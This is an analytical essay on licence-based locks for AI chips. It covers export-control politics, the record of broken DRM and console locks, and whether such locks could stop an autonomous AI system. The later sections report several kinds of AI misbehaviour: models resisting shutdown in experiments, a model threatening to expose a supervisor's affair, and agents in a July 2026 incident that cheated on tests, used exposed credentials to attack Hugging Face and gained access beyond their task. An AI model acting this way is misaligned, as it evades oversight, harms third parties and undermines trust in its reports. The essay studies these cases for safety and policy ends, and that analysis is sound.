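In their July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first, Transformer reported. The association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

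The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answered such objections by saying that prototypes of location checks already worked on the H100 and that Nvidia had called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". It added that trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before a law required it, but opposed the deployment that could provide that proof.

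By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, which carries a Reuters report, describes it as an optional update that customers could install to monitor their chips. Nvidia had demonstrated the location feature privately but not yet released it. The company announced the monitoring tool that month under the name Fleet Intelligence.

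Foster later told MIT Technology Review, in a November 2026 interview, that Nvidia had been more confident in private than its trade association was in public. He said the company's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this" (interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The existence of Fleet Intelligence makes his account plausible, but Nvidia's engineers could have been sure that they could build a location check while the association doubted that it would work reliably on every exported chip.

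On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further, announcing that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

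According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's announcement omitted a starting date, a list of the chips covered and the consequences for a company that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and well-resourced opponents might be able to falsify a location.

At least one seller seems willing to accept the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at the server company International Computer Concepts, calling the new export rules "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped those customers get approval to buy chips. His answer suggests that buyers may accept monitoring if they can't get chips without it, though they might object to a mechanism that could switch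 the chips off.

Nvidia has not abandoned its position of August 2025. Customers know about the Fleet Intelligence software, and Nvidia presents it as a way to monitor and verify chips, not to disable them. In 2025, however, the company defended phone-tracking features as optional and under the user's control. Foreign neoclouds that want to buy from Nvidia will no longer be able to opt out of Fleet Intelligence.

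The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. On the day of the hearing, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for the first time for a group of chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, that committee members wanted in the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the location requirement now has a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

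Foster already plans a stricter bill for the new year. It would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips and prevent a chip from connecting until its license had been verified, according to Newsroom America. This would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Foster is one of the act's sponsors, so opponents who saw location tracking as a first step towards control can now cite his plans in support of their argument.

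## Do technical locks hold when the owner wants them removed?

Many security specialists doubt that a lock on a chip would work for long, because the owner can study the chip in private for as long as it takes. Rohlf (2024), a critic of the CNAS and RAND proposals, calls them "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that restrict what people can do with films, games and other products they have bought. He expects a determined government to find and use any flaw in a chip lock.

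Outsiders, many of them hobbyists, have defeated nearly all the well-known DRM systems, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to build such a lock. But they needed anywhere from a few hours to more than twelve years, and some of the reasons they succeeded apply much less to AI chips than to films.

### One break for everyone

The best-known explanation of why DRM fails is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers. It uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied files, from swapping discs to online networks. The paper assumes that some users will always manage to copy anything a company distributes widely, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link those people to one another.

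If people can share copies of a film, its lock has to hold against every buyer, including the most skilled, because one unprotected copy can supply everyone else. A stronger lock may delay that first copy, but it doesn't stop the copy from spreading.

Methods of attack can spread just as copies can. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if an attacker can use what they learn from breaking one device to break the others, and strong if they have to start again on each device. They judged most commercial DRM weak in this sense, and observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system in use up to then.

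The paper's argument has limits that matter for AI chips. It concerns goods that companies sell to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and leaves out military and industrial secrets. Biddle and colleagues thought corporate customers were a smaller threat because they mostly try to obey the law. They also thought even a weak lock could be highly effective if the people who wanted to share files were in small, isolated groups.

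### Secret keys that escaped

DVDs went on sale in Japan in late 1996, with encryption meant to let only licensed players read them. In October 1999, a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released a program that removed the encryption. The encryption was weak, and one software player's key was poorly protected. The designers had planned for leaks by giving each player manufacturer its own keys, so that new discs could shut out a compromised player, but the weak encryption left the other keys just as exposed.

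The film studios sued people who published the program and won in New York in 2000, but Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. By then the code was on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts. DVD sales kept growing for years. The lock no longer prevented copying, but most customers still found it easier to buy or rent a film than to copy one.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video as it travels from a player to a screen. Intel published the first version in 2000, and within two years cryptographers had warned that a design flaw could expose the master key used to generate every device's keys. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Until then, the system's administrators could block any device whose keys had leaked, but blocking became mostly ineffective once anyone could generate keys for a new device.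 Intel threatened to sue manufacturers who used the leaked key. Newer versions of HDCP have a different design, but most televisions already in homes could not switch to it.

Operating licenses avoid part of this problem because a licensed chip stores only a public key, whereas HDCP put secrets derived from the master key into every device. Biddle and colleagues similarly wrote that tying a program to one machine is easier than protecting a film, because the film's lock must hide a secret as well as resist tampering.

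A private key can still leak through its holder's mistakes. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in November 2006, ran only software that Sony had signed, much as a licensed chip would run only firmware that its manufacturer had signed. In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow announced that Sony had exposed a private key by misapplying a mathematically sound signature method. George Hotz, an American hacker, published another of the console's keys a few days later. Sony had no way to recall the consoles that people had already modified, but it issued firmware with new keys, shut modified consoles out of its online network and sued Hotz, who settled in 2011.

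Sony had also given skilled people a reason to attack the PlayStation 3. Owners could install Linux on early models until April 2010, when Sony removed the option through an update. The console's defences had held for more than three years before that, but attackers broke them within nine months of the update.

### Two consoles that lasted longer

The PlayStation 5 came out in November 2020. Hackers jailbroke some versions of its firmware over the following years, but a jailbreak that affected most owners took almost six years. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported it at the end of September. According to Barr's *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (2026), it let practically any PlayStation 5 play whole libraries of games without payment.

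Sony responded with an update that owners had to install to use online features. On 19 October a modder posted a video that appeared to show an updated console unlocked as well, and Sony released another update two days later. Sony's remaining leverage is that people who want to play online depend on its servers. An owner who never goes online can ignore the updates. The owner of an AI chip with a working lock could not ignore them if each new license required up-to-date firmware, but a chip that somebody had already unlocked would no longer need licenses.

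Microsoft's Xbox One is the best evidence that a lock can hold. Microsoft released it in November 2013, and for years it ran only officially signed games and older titles that Microsoft had approved, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. In March 2026, more than twelve years after the release, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the console's startup code. TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft had stopped making the console in 2020.

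According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update, but the attack works only on the original Xbox One model and is too complex for widespread use. In late October, Barr found that hackers had not yet broken into the newer Series X and Series S consoles the way they had broken into the PlayStation 5.

Engineering was probably not the only reason the Xbox One resisted attack. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run their own software in a separate developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available on PCs, so hobbyists had less to gain from breaking its locks. Barr similarly links the attacks on Sony to customers' anger at the company, including over its plan to stop making game discs. A government whose AI chips had stopped for lack of a license would have a much stronger reason to attack, and no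 permitted alternative like developer mode.

### A limit that had to recognise the work

Nvidia has already built its own lock into graphics processors. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of its gaming cards that gamers could not find them. On 25 February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, which detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed.

Less than three weeks after introducing the limit, Nvidia accidentally removed it in some configurations by publishing a test version of its driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. Nvidia withdrew that version and built a revised limit into later cards. Developers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it in May 2022. Ethereum stopped relying on miners that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit the next month.

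Some attackers targeted the company instead of the card. In February 2022 a group that had broken into Nvidia's network demanded that it remove the limit, and published stolen data that included two expired certificates for signing software. Petrie's firmware design would give thieves more reason to break into the manufacturer's network, since it relies on the manufacturer's signing key as well as the regulator's.

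The limit was weak mainly because it had to distinguish mining from everything else a graphics card does, while miners could keep changing their programs. Petrie pointed out that a license that counts clock cycles avoids this difficulty. A guarantee processor that had to recognise a forbidden kind of training would face a problem closer to Nvidia's. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against users who disguised their work.

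### A workshop that hired its own experts

Console hackers mostly work for interest or reputation, but SPS, an independent train workshop in Poland, paid specialists to remove a lock because the workshop was losing money. SPS had beaten Newag for the work of maintaining Newag trains that belonged to the regional railway of Lower Silesia. In 2022, several of the trains would not start after maintenance. SPS hired three members of a hacking team called Dragon Sector, who had trains running again by August, about three months after they started.

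Dragon Sector concluded that the control software contained undocumented code that disabled the trains under certain conditions, such as after a long stay at a competitor's workshop. The team found similar code in other operators' trains and announced its findings in December 2023. Newag denied installing such locks and sued SPS and the researchers.

Newag's trains resemble AI chips more closely than DVDs do, because they are expensive industrial machines whose users had a strong financial motive to remove the lock and could afford experts. However, the lock was only software and relied partly on secrecy, so the case provides little evidence about protected hardware. It does show that a small professional team can defeat such a lock quickly when an idle machine costs more than the experts' fees.

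### What a short delay is worth

Game publishers pay for Denuvo, software that makes it hard to run an unpaid copy of a PC game, even though they expect it to fail eventually. They want it to hold while the game sells best. Denuvo charges by subscription, and many publishers quietly drop it a few months after a game's release, according to McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*.

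William Volckmann, a researcher at the Institute for Private Capital, estimated how much that time is worth. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and December 2022. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his results by the week in which somebody defeated the protection:

| When the protection failed | Estimated loss of total revenue |
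|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

A game that would have earned $50 million would lose about $10 million if hackers broke its lock in the release week. A lock that held for six weeks would save about $7.5 million of that. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that hackers did not break expensive or well-reviewed games any faster than others, which makes it less likely that the losses simply reflect which games they chose. Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove the lock after twelve weeks at little cost.

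Denuvo now often fails to provide even that. In late 2025 hackers found a general bypass that worked on many games. Before then, they usually had to defeat each game separately. By April 2026, HotHardware relayed reports that people could crack or bypass every single-player game Denuvo had protected, apart from virtual-reality titles. TechSpot found that hackers had got past the protection on major releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours. To use the bypass, people had to turn off security features on their own computers.

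Denuvo fought back with online checks and a lawsuit. Some games from the publisher 2K reportedly gained a mandatory online check every 14 days (Craig, *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks*). This made a one-time lock more like an expiring license and added inconvenience for paying customers. In September, Denuvo sued an anonymous hacker known as voices38, who answered that "everything will continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). But a group responsible for many of the bypasses reportedly disbanded later that month, with one member citing the legal risk (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026).

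A lock that holds only briefly is less useful on an AI chip than on a game. Most of a game's sales come early, so the lock has already protected them by the time it fails. But an AI chip unlocked after twelve weeks can still do years of useful work.

### How long each lock held

| Lock | In use from | Public defeat | How long it held | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | November 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years | Weak encryption and an exposed key |
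| HDCP | February 2000 | September 2010 | About 10½ years | Master key exposed by a design flaw |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | About 4 years | Signing error by Sony |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | September 2026 | Almost 6 years on most firmware | Flaw shared by many consoles |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | Physical attack on the original model |
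| Nvidia's mining limit | February 2021 | March 2021 in part, May 2022 in full | Under 3 weeks, then about 14 months | Nvidia's own driver, then software the limit failed to restrain |
| Newag trains | Early 2022 | August 2022 | A few months | Experts analysed the control software |
| Denuvo | A game's release day | Differs by game | Often weeks or longer until 2025, sometimes hours in 2026 | A general bypass replaced work on each game |

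These figures cover only public defeats. Somebody may have broken HDCP or the Xbox One earlier and kept it secret, and a government that broke the lock on an AI chip would have good reason to do the same. The times are also measured from each product's release, although many attackers began work later. Biddle and colleagues noticed that people broke DVD encryption soon after computers became able to store and share films, which suggests that the lock lasted three years partly because people had little reason to break it before then.

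### A copied film and a training cluster

The best reply to the comparison with DRM is that an unlocked chip can't be copied. Once someone breaks the DRM on a film, people can copy and share the unlocked file, but a developer training a frontier model may need more than 100,000 working chips. This reply holds only if the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip.

Rohlf, although a sceptic, also wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip had the same software flaw, one method would defeat them all cheaply, but the cost could be much higher if the attacker had to extract a different key from each chip with special equipment.

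Suppose, using invented figures, that finding a way past the lock costs $20 million. Applying it then costs $10 a chip if the flaw is in shared firmware, or $5,000 a chip if someone has to work on each one by hand. For *N* chips, the average cost of unlocking one is $20 million ÷ *N*, plus the $10 or $5,000.

| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip, shared flaw | Cost per chip, separate work |
|---|---|---|
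| 1 | About $20 million | About $20 million |
| 1,000 | $20,010 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,010 | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | $210 | $5,200 |

If the chips share a flaw, the attack's cost per chip keeps falling, almost without limit, as the cluster grows. If each chip needs separate work, the cost per chip can't fall below the cost of that work, but $5,000 is not much to add to a chip that sells for around $30,000. It matters even less to the attacker Petrie describes, who has $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip. After spending $20 million on the method, the attacker could still spend up to $98,000 on each chip.

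The time needed to remove the locks may therefore be a better defence than the cost. If each chip takes a specialist one day, 50 specialists would need 200 working days for 10,000 chips and 2,000 for 100,000. Even without days off, 2,000 days is more than five years, and the chips would be out of date by then. A large laboratory could hire more people or automate the work, but that would make it harder to hide.

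The altered chips also have to keep working. If physical alterations caused each chip to fail one extra time a year on average, a 10,000-chip cluster would have about 27 extra failures a day, roughly three times the rate of interruptions on Meta's larger Llama 3 cluster. An owner who had altered the hardware secretly could also hardly return faulty parts to the manufacturer.

None of this protects much against smaller jobs, since a few hundred unlocked chips may be enough to run many copies of a trained model. A model's weights are also a file, like a film, so the darknet argument applies to encrypted weights almost unchanged. If someone extracts the weights in readable form from a single machine, anyone who receives a copy can run the model on ordinary hardware. However, a developer that keeps the weights on a few well-guarded servers gives would-be copiers fewer chances than a studio that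 sells millions of discs.

A leaked signing key is worse than any flaw in a single chip, because it can unlock every chip that relies on it without any physical work. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a satellite broadcaster's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key. The same reasoning supports Petrie's proposal to give each batch of chips its own key. If a million chips were split into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, which is still enough for a sizeable cluster.

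### With the machine in hand

Attestation raises a similar problem, because each chip has to hold a private key. In 2025, several research teams with physical access to servers defeated the hardware protections that Intel's and AMD's attestation relies on, and one team showed that this could also undermine trust in Nvidia's attestation. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

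That answer may satisfy a cloud customer, whose provider can restrict physical access to the machines, but it is little help to a regulator who distrusts the provider. A government that relied on existing attestation to check a rival's chips would also need inspectors, or at least seals on the machines, to show that nobody had opened them.

### Which locks fail, and how much time others might buy

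Locks that depend on a secret shared by many devices have the worst record. Software-only locks have done nearly as badly, because the owner can study the software and one discovery may work on every copy. A simple firmware license on today's chips would have to protect both the manufacturer's key and shared code. The cases give no firm basis for expecting it to hold for more than a few months against a well-funded owner, though it might last for years against owners with little desire to remove it. Nvidia's mining limit is also a reason for caution about rules that have to recognise forbidden work.

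Locks built into the silicon have done better. The Xbox One's lock held for the console's whole commercial life, and the attack that finally broke it still requires difficult work on each console. This is only one case, and the attackers were not governments. A chip lock of similar quality might hold off smugglers and private companies for several years.

A lock that holds for several years could be enough, because chips become obsolete quickly. Suppose a manufacturer sells one model for two years and each chip remains useful for frontier training for three. If the lock fails four years after the model's launch, the chips from the first year of sales are already obsolete, and those from the second year have at most a year of frontier work left. If it fails after 14 months, as Nvidia's mining limit did, every chip sold so far has at least 22 months left, and the manufacturer may have to halt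 sales until it has a new design.

Locks may not hold as long now as they did in the past. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) describes amateurs using AI tools to take apart games and locked consoles, work that once required rare skills. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before they ship a chip, but they cannot correct a mistake in the silicon once customers have it. Rohlf adds that even software fixes are hard to deliver to a device in an adversary's hands.

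The delay a lock provides starts when the owner receives the chips, not when a regulator decides to stop them. A state that expected to lose its licenses one day could begin work on the lock at once, say nothing if it succeeded, and go on renewing its licenses. If it needed three years and the order to stop came in the fourth, the lock would cause no delay after the order. Inspectors who regularly took chips away for examination might discover alterations before then, but they would be less likely to notice a stolen key or a flaw that the owner had found but not yet used.

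## Would the dependence stop an autonomous AI system?

Designers have aimed most chip locks at human attackers. For a lock to stop an AI system that is acting on its own, four conditions must hold:

1. The system cannot get the required input from people by deceiving or pressuring them.
2. It cannot move to hardware that has no lock.
3. It cannot alter the component that checks for the input.
4. It cannot do the harm before the current license runs out.

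The dependence would fail if any one of the four conditions failed. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because a system capable enough to break one condition has a better chance of breaking the rest. How often a system would try to break them depends on whether it has a reason to keep running.

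### Why a system might avoid being switched off

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nearly any goal provides such a reason. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes Russell's best-known version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch helps it to succeed. The same goes for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. The machine needs only a goal and enough intelligence to see what could stop it from reaching that goal; it doesn't need to fear death. By the same reasoning, a system running on a licensed chip would have a reason to make sure that its licence kept being renewed.

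Thornley (2024) formalizes this worry in three theorems in *The shutdown problem*. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, and not about whether it interfered with the button. Such an agent will try to keep the button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on.

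Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that these arguments leave out how a request to stop can change what a system prefers. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but it drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it gives weight to people's wishes or because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong. Thorstad also points out that a system may have many goals, and that a catastrophe would set back most of them. Concluding that it would resist shutdown even then requires assuming that it cares very little about people, which Russell's argument does not establish.

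Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove another theorem, about situations that a system never met in training. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of those sets would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it never met one in training.

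Experiments provide evidence for both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

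Thorstad reads these results mainly as a case for clear instructions. But engineered dependence is a safeguard for when instructions have already failed, and an experiment in which clear instructions usually worked provides little evidence about that situation. Thorstad also notes that nothing harmful depended on the models' behaviour. All three models date from 2025 and are now well behind the frontier.

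### The off-switch game

One way to remove the motive is to make a system unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is trying to benefit a human but does not know the value, *U*, that a proposed action would have for that human. *U* can be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, which is worth *E*[*U*], the probability-weighted average of the possible values. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

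A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth *E*[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

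- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the bad outcome.

The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that its plan is good. The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

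This beats acting only if *e* is below one third.

Wrongful refusals, rather than wrongful approvals, give the robot a reason to bypass the human. If the human approved everything, waiting would be worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot would have no reason to avoid asking, but asking would protect nobody. The testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission requests approved about 86% of dangerous commands. With an approver like that, acting alone is better in this example if the approver also refuses more than about 7% of good proposals.

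Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), later work by three of the same researchers and Smitha Milli found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve that person better by not always obeying. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a very unsure robot would ask so often that it would hardly be useful.

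*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can make it better for a robot to act without asking. In its example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, and thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5, only slightly more, because the robot is already 90% sure that the user will like the hotel. If the user errs at rate *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so booking without asking is better once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold would be even lower if the robot were more confident that the user would like the hotel.

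The robot might also listen to the answer and then ignore it. Whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about human preferences, and Neth argues that designers who cannot specify the right goals for a system will find it just as hard to specify the right initial beliefs. This seems to me the game's decisive weakness as a safeguard, though not as an explanation of what makes deference rational.

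### Systems that aim to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose reversing the system's motive by making shutdown its single final goal, then putting an obstacle in its way. If designers are worried about hacking, for example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled codebreaker could open. A system that cannot hack would do useful work in return for people opening the safe. One that learns to hack would open the safe and shut itself down.

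The goal of shutting down would also limit excessive use of resources, because a system can't do anything more once it has shut down. A system told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to check.

Conitzer would make shutdown the system's primary goal and ordinary work its secondary one. The system would run inside two nested enclosures, with the off switch between them. Any ability that worried the designers should be enough for the system to escape the inner enclosure, while the outer one should be as strong as possible. For instance, designers could make the system shut down at once if it visited a certain public website. A system that gained free access to the internet could then stop immediately and would have no reason to do anything else first.

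A system whose goal is to be shut down would have no reason to obtain license renewals by deceit. It might instead have a reason to behave badly so that people would refuse to renew. Goldstein and Robinson consider this objection but do not think it fatal. They also concede that training might give a system a different goal from the one intended, and that a dangerous system could behave well in tests to get itself released. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a system that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake may stay on to keep taking them.

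According to Conitzer, a proof of safety would require that designers have anticipated every dangerous ability and that abilities grow gradually enough for a weaker system to reach the off switch before a dangerous one exists. The weaker system would then have to switch itself off, and people would have to stop building stronger ones. That last requirement has little to do with engineering, and a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an obvious incentive to make the switch harder to reach. Conitzer also imagines people coming to rely on a system that one day reaches its off switch. Their dependence on the system would then cause the harm.

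A less drastic proposal would make a system indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes small simulated agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to choose evenly between short and long runs and to collect as many coins as possible in either. But an indifferent agent can earn less. If a short run earned 1 coin and a long run earned 10, an ordinary agent would always choose the long run, while an indifferent one would average 5.5 coins.

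### What the agents did in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not match any of these designs. The fullest account of their conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had been testing agents' hacking skills with a set of exercises. The exercises' designers estimated that 30% to 40% of them were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat.

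| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | One agent sets up the main message board, and more than 50 join within hours |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July, early morning | An agent finds a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others join in |
| 11 July, afternoon | Agents can run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
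| 12 July, early | Many agents' runs end at the same time, and the attack subsides |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |

Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They kept going because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly did so to learn more about the scorer, and recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task.

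The agents' behavior did not fit Russell's argument. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would produce information for the rest. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. The agent that had started the board gave its findings to another agent with the same exercise and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Agents can therefore be hard to stop even if they don't protect themselves, because a shared project can continue after individual members are lost.

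METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could redact details. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, and had trained some agents to collaborate, which may partly explain how readily they helped one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

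### Getting the input from people

Attempts to deceive people were rare. Greenblatt's representative example of the worst attempts the investigators found is an agent submitting a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents had little need to deceive anyone, because they had found credentials that people had left exposed. A license tied to one chip and one use would be harder to obtain this way than a password. But the server that automatically signs licenses has its own passwords, and a system that obtained those could approve its own renewals.

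An AI system could also put pressure on the key holder. Thorstad recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A tamper-proof enclosure would not prevent this kind of threat, which targets the person in charge of the switch. If several key holders had to sign, the system would need to influence more people, but it might deceive them all at once if they relied on the same report.

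Even an honest and careful key holder may not know what to refuse. METR's investigators spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of free computing to reconstruct one week of activity. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. An official who had to sign a renewal every week would have less time and probably less evidence. If that official also relied on AI reviewers, the decision to renew would depend partly on the honesty of systems like the one under review.

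### Chips without locks

A license works only on chips that check for one. When the first locked chips go on sale, every AI chip already in use will have no lock, and owners will keep many of them running for years. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the locks would take 18 months to four years. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, the unlocked stock would grow between roughly threefold and sixteenfold in that time.

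After that, the share of computing power without locks would fall quickly, but the amount might not. The table uses invented figures for a case in which computing power equal to 10 million of today's chips exists when locks are introduced, the total doubles each year, and owners retire a tenth of their existing capacity annually.

| Years after locks arrive | Total (millions) | Unlocked if every new chip has a lock | Unlocked if 5% of new chips do not |
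|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| 1 | 20 | 9.0 (45%) | 9.6 (48%) |
| 2 | 40 | 8.1 (20%) | 9.7 (24%) |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 (9%) | 10.9 (14%) |
| 4 | 160 | 6.6 (4%) | 14.2 (9%) |

If every new chip has a lock, only 4% of computing power is unlocked after four years, but that is still two thirds of the original amount. If 5% of new chips have no lock, the unlocked share falls to 9%, but the amount of unlocked computing power grows by more than 40%.

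The unlocked share of chips matters more in a race to train the largest models. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a stock of chips that could support 100 of them today could, four years from now, support less than half of one. For a system that is only trying to keep running, the number of unlocked chips matters more. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, 1,000 copies need 8,000, or about one in every 800 of the unlocked chips that remain after four years in the stricter scenario.

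Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing data-centre chips, followed by inspections and a recall to fit some of them with locks. They would probably exempt consumer graphics processors, although they acknowledge that Nvidia's best gaming products are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips. They expect criminals to use these consumer chips on a small scale, but argue that this poses little danger as long as the weights of powerful models stay on protected hardware. That argument is reasonable for criminals, who would have to steal the weights, but less reassuring for an AI system that manages to copy its own weights, since one compromised machine may be enough.

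METR describes no such copying in its account. The agents gained access to a cloud machine rented by another company's customer, but they used it to reach the internet and run code. Their models presumably kept running on OpenAI's chips, so an expired license on those chips would have stopped the agents.

### Altering the component that checks

The advantage of hardware locks over software ones is clearest against an autonomous AI system, because a program cannot rewrite a chip's circuits or, unless it finds a flaw, replace firmware without the manufacturer's signature. A dead-man switch that runs as ordinary software on the same network as the agents is much more exposed to tampering. During the July incident, agents obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service that they were supposed to use only for installing software.

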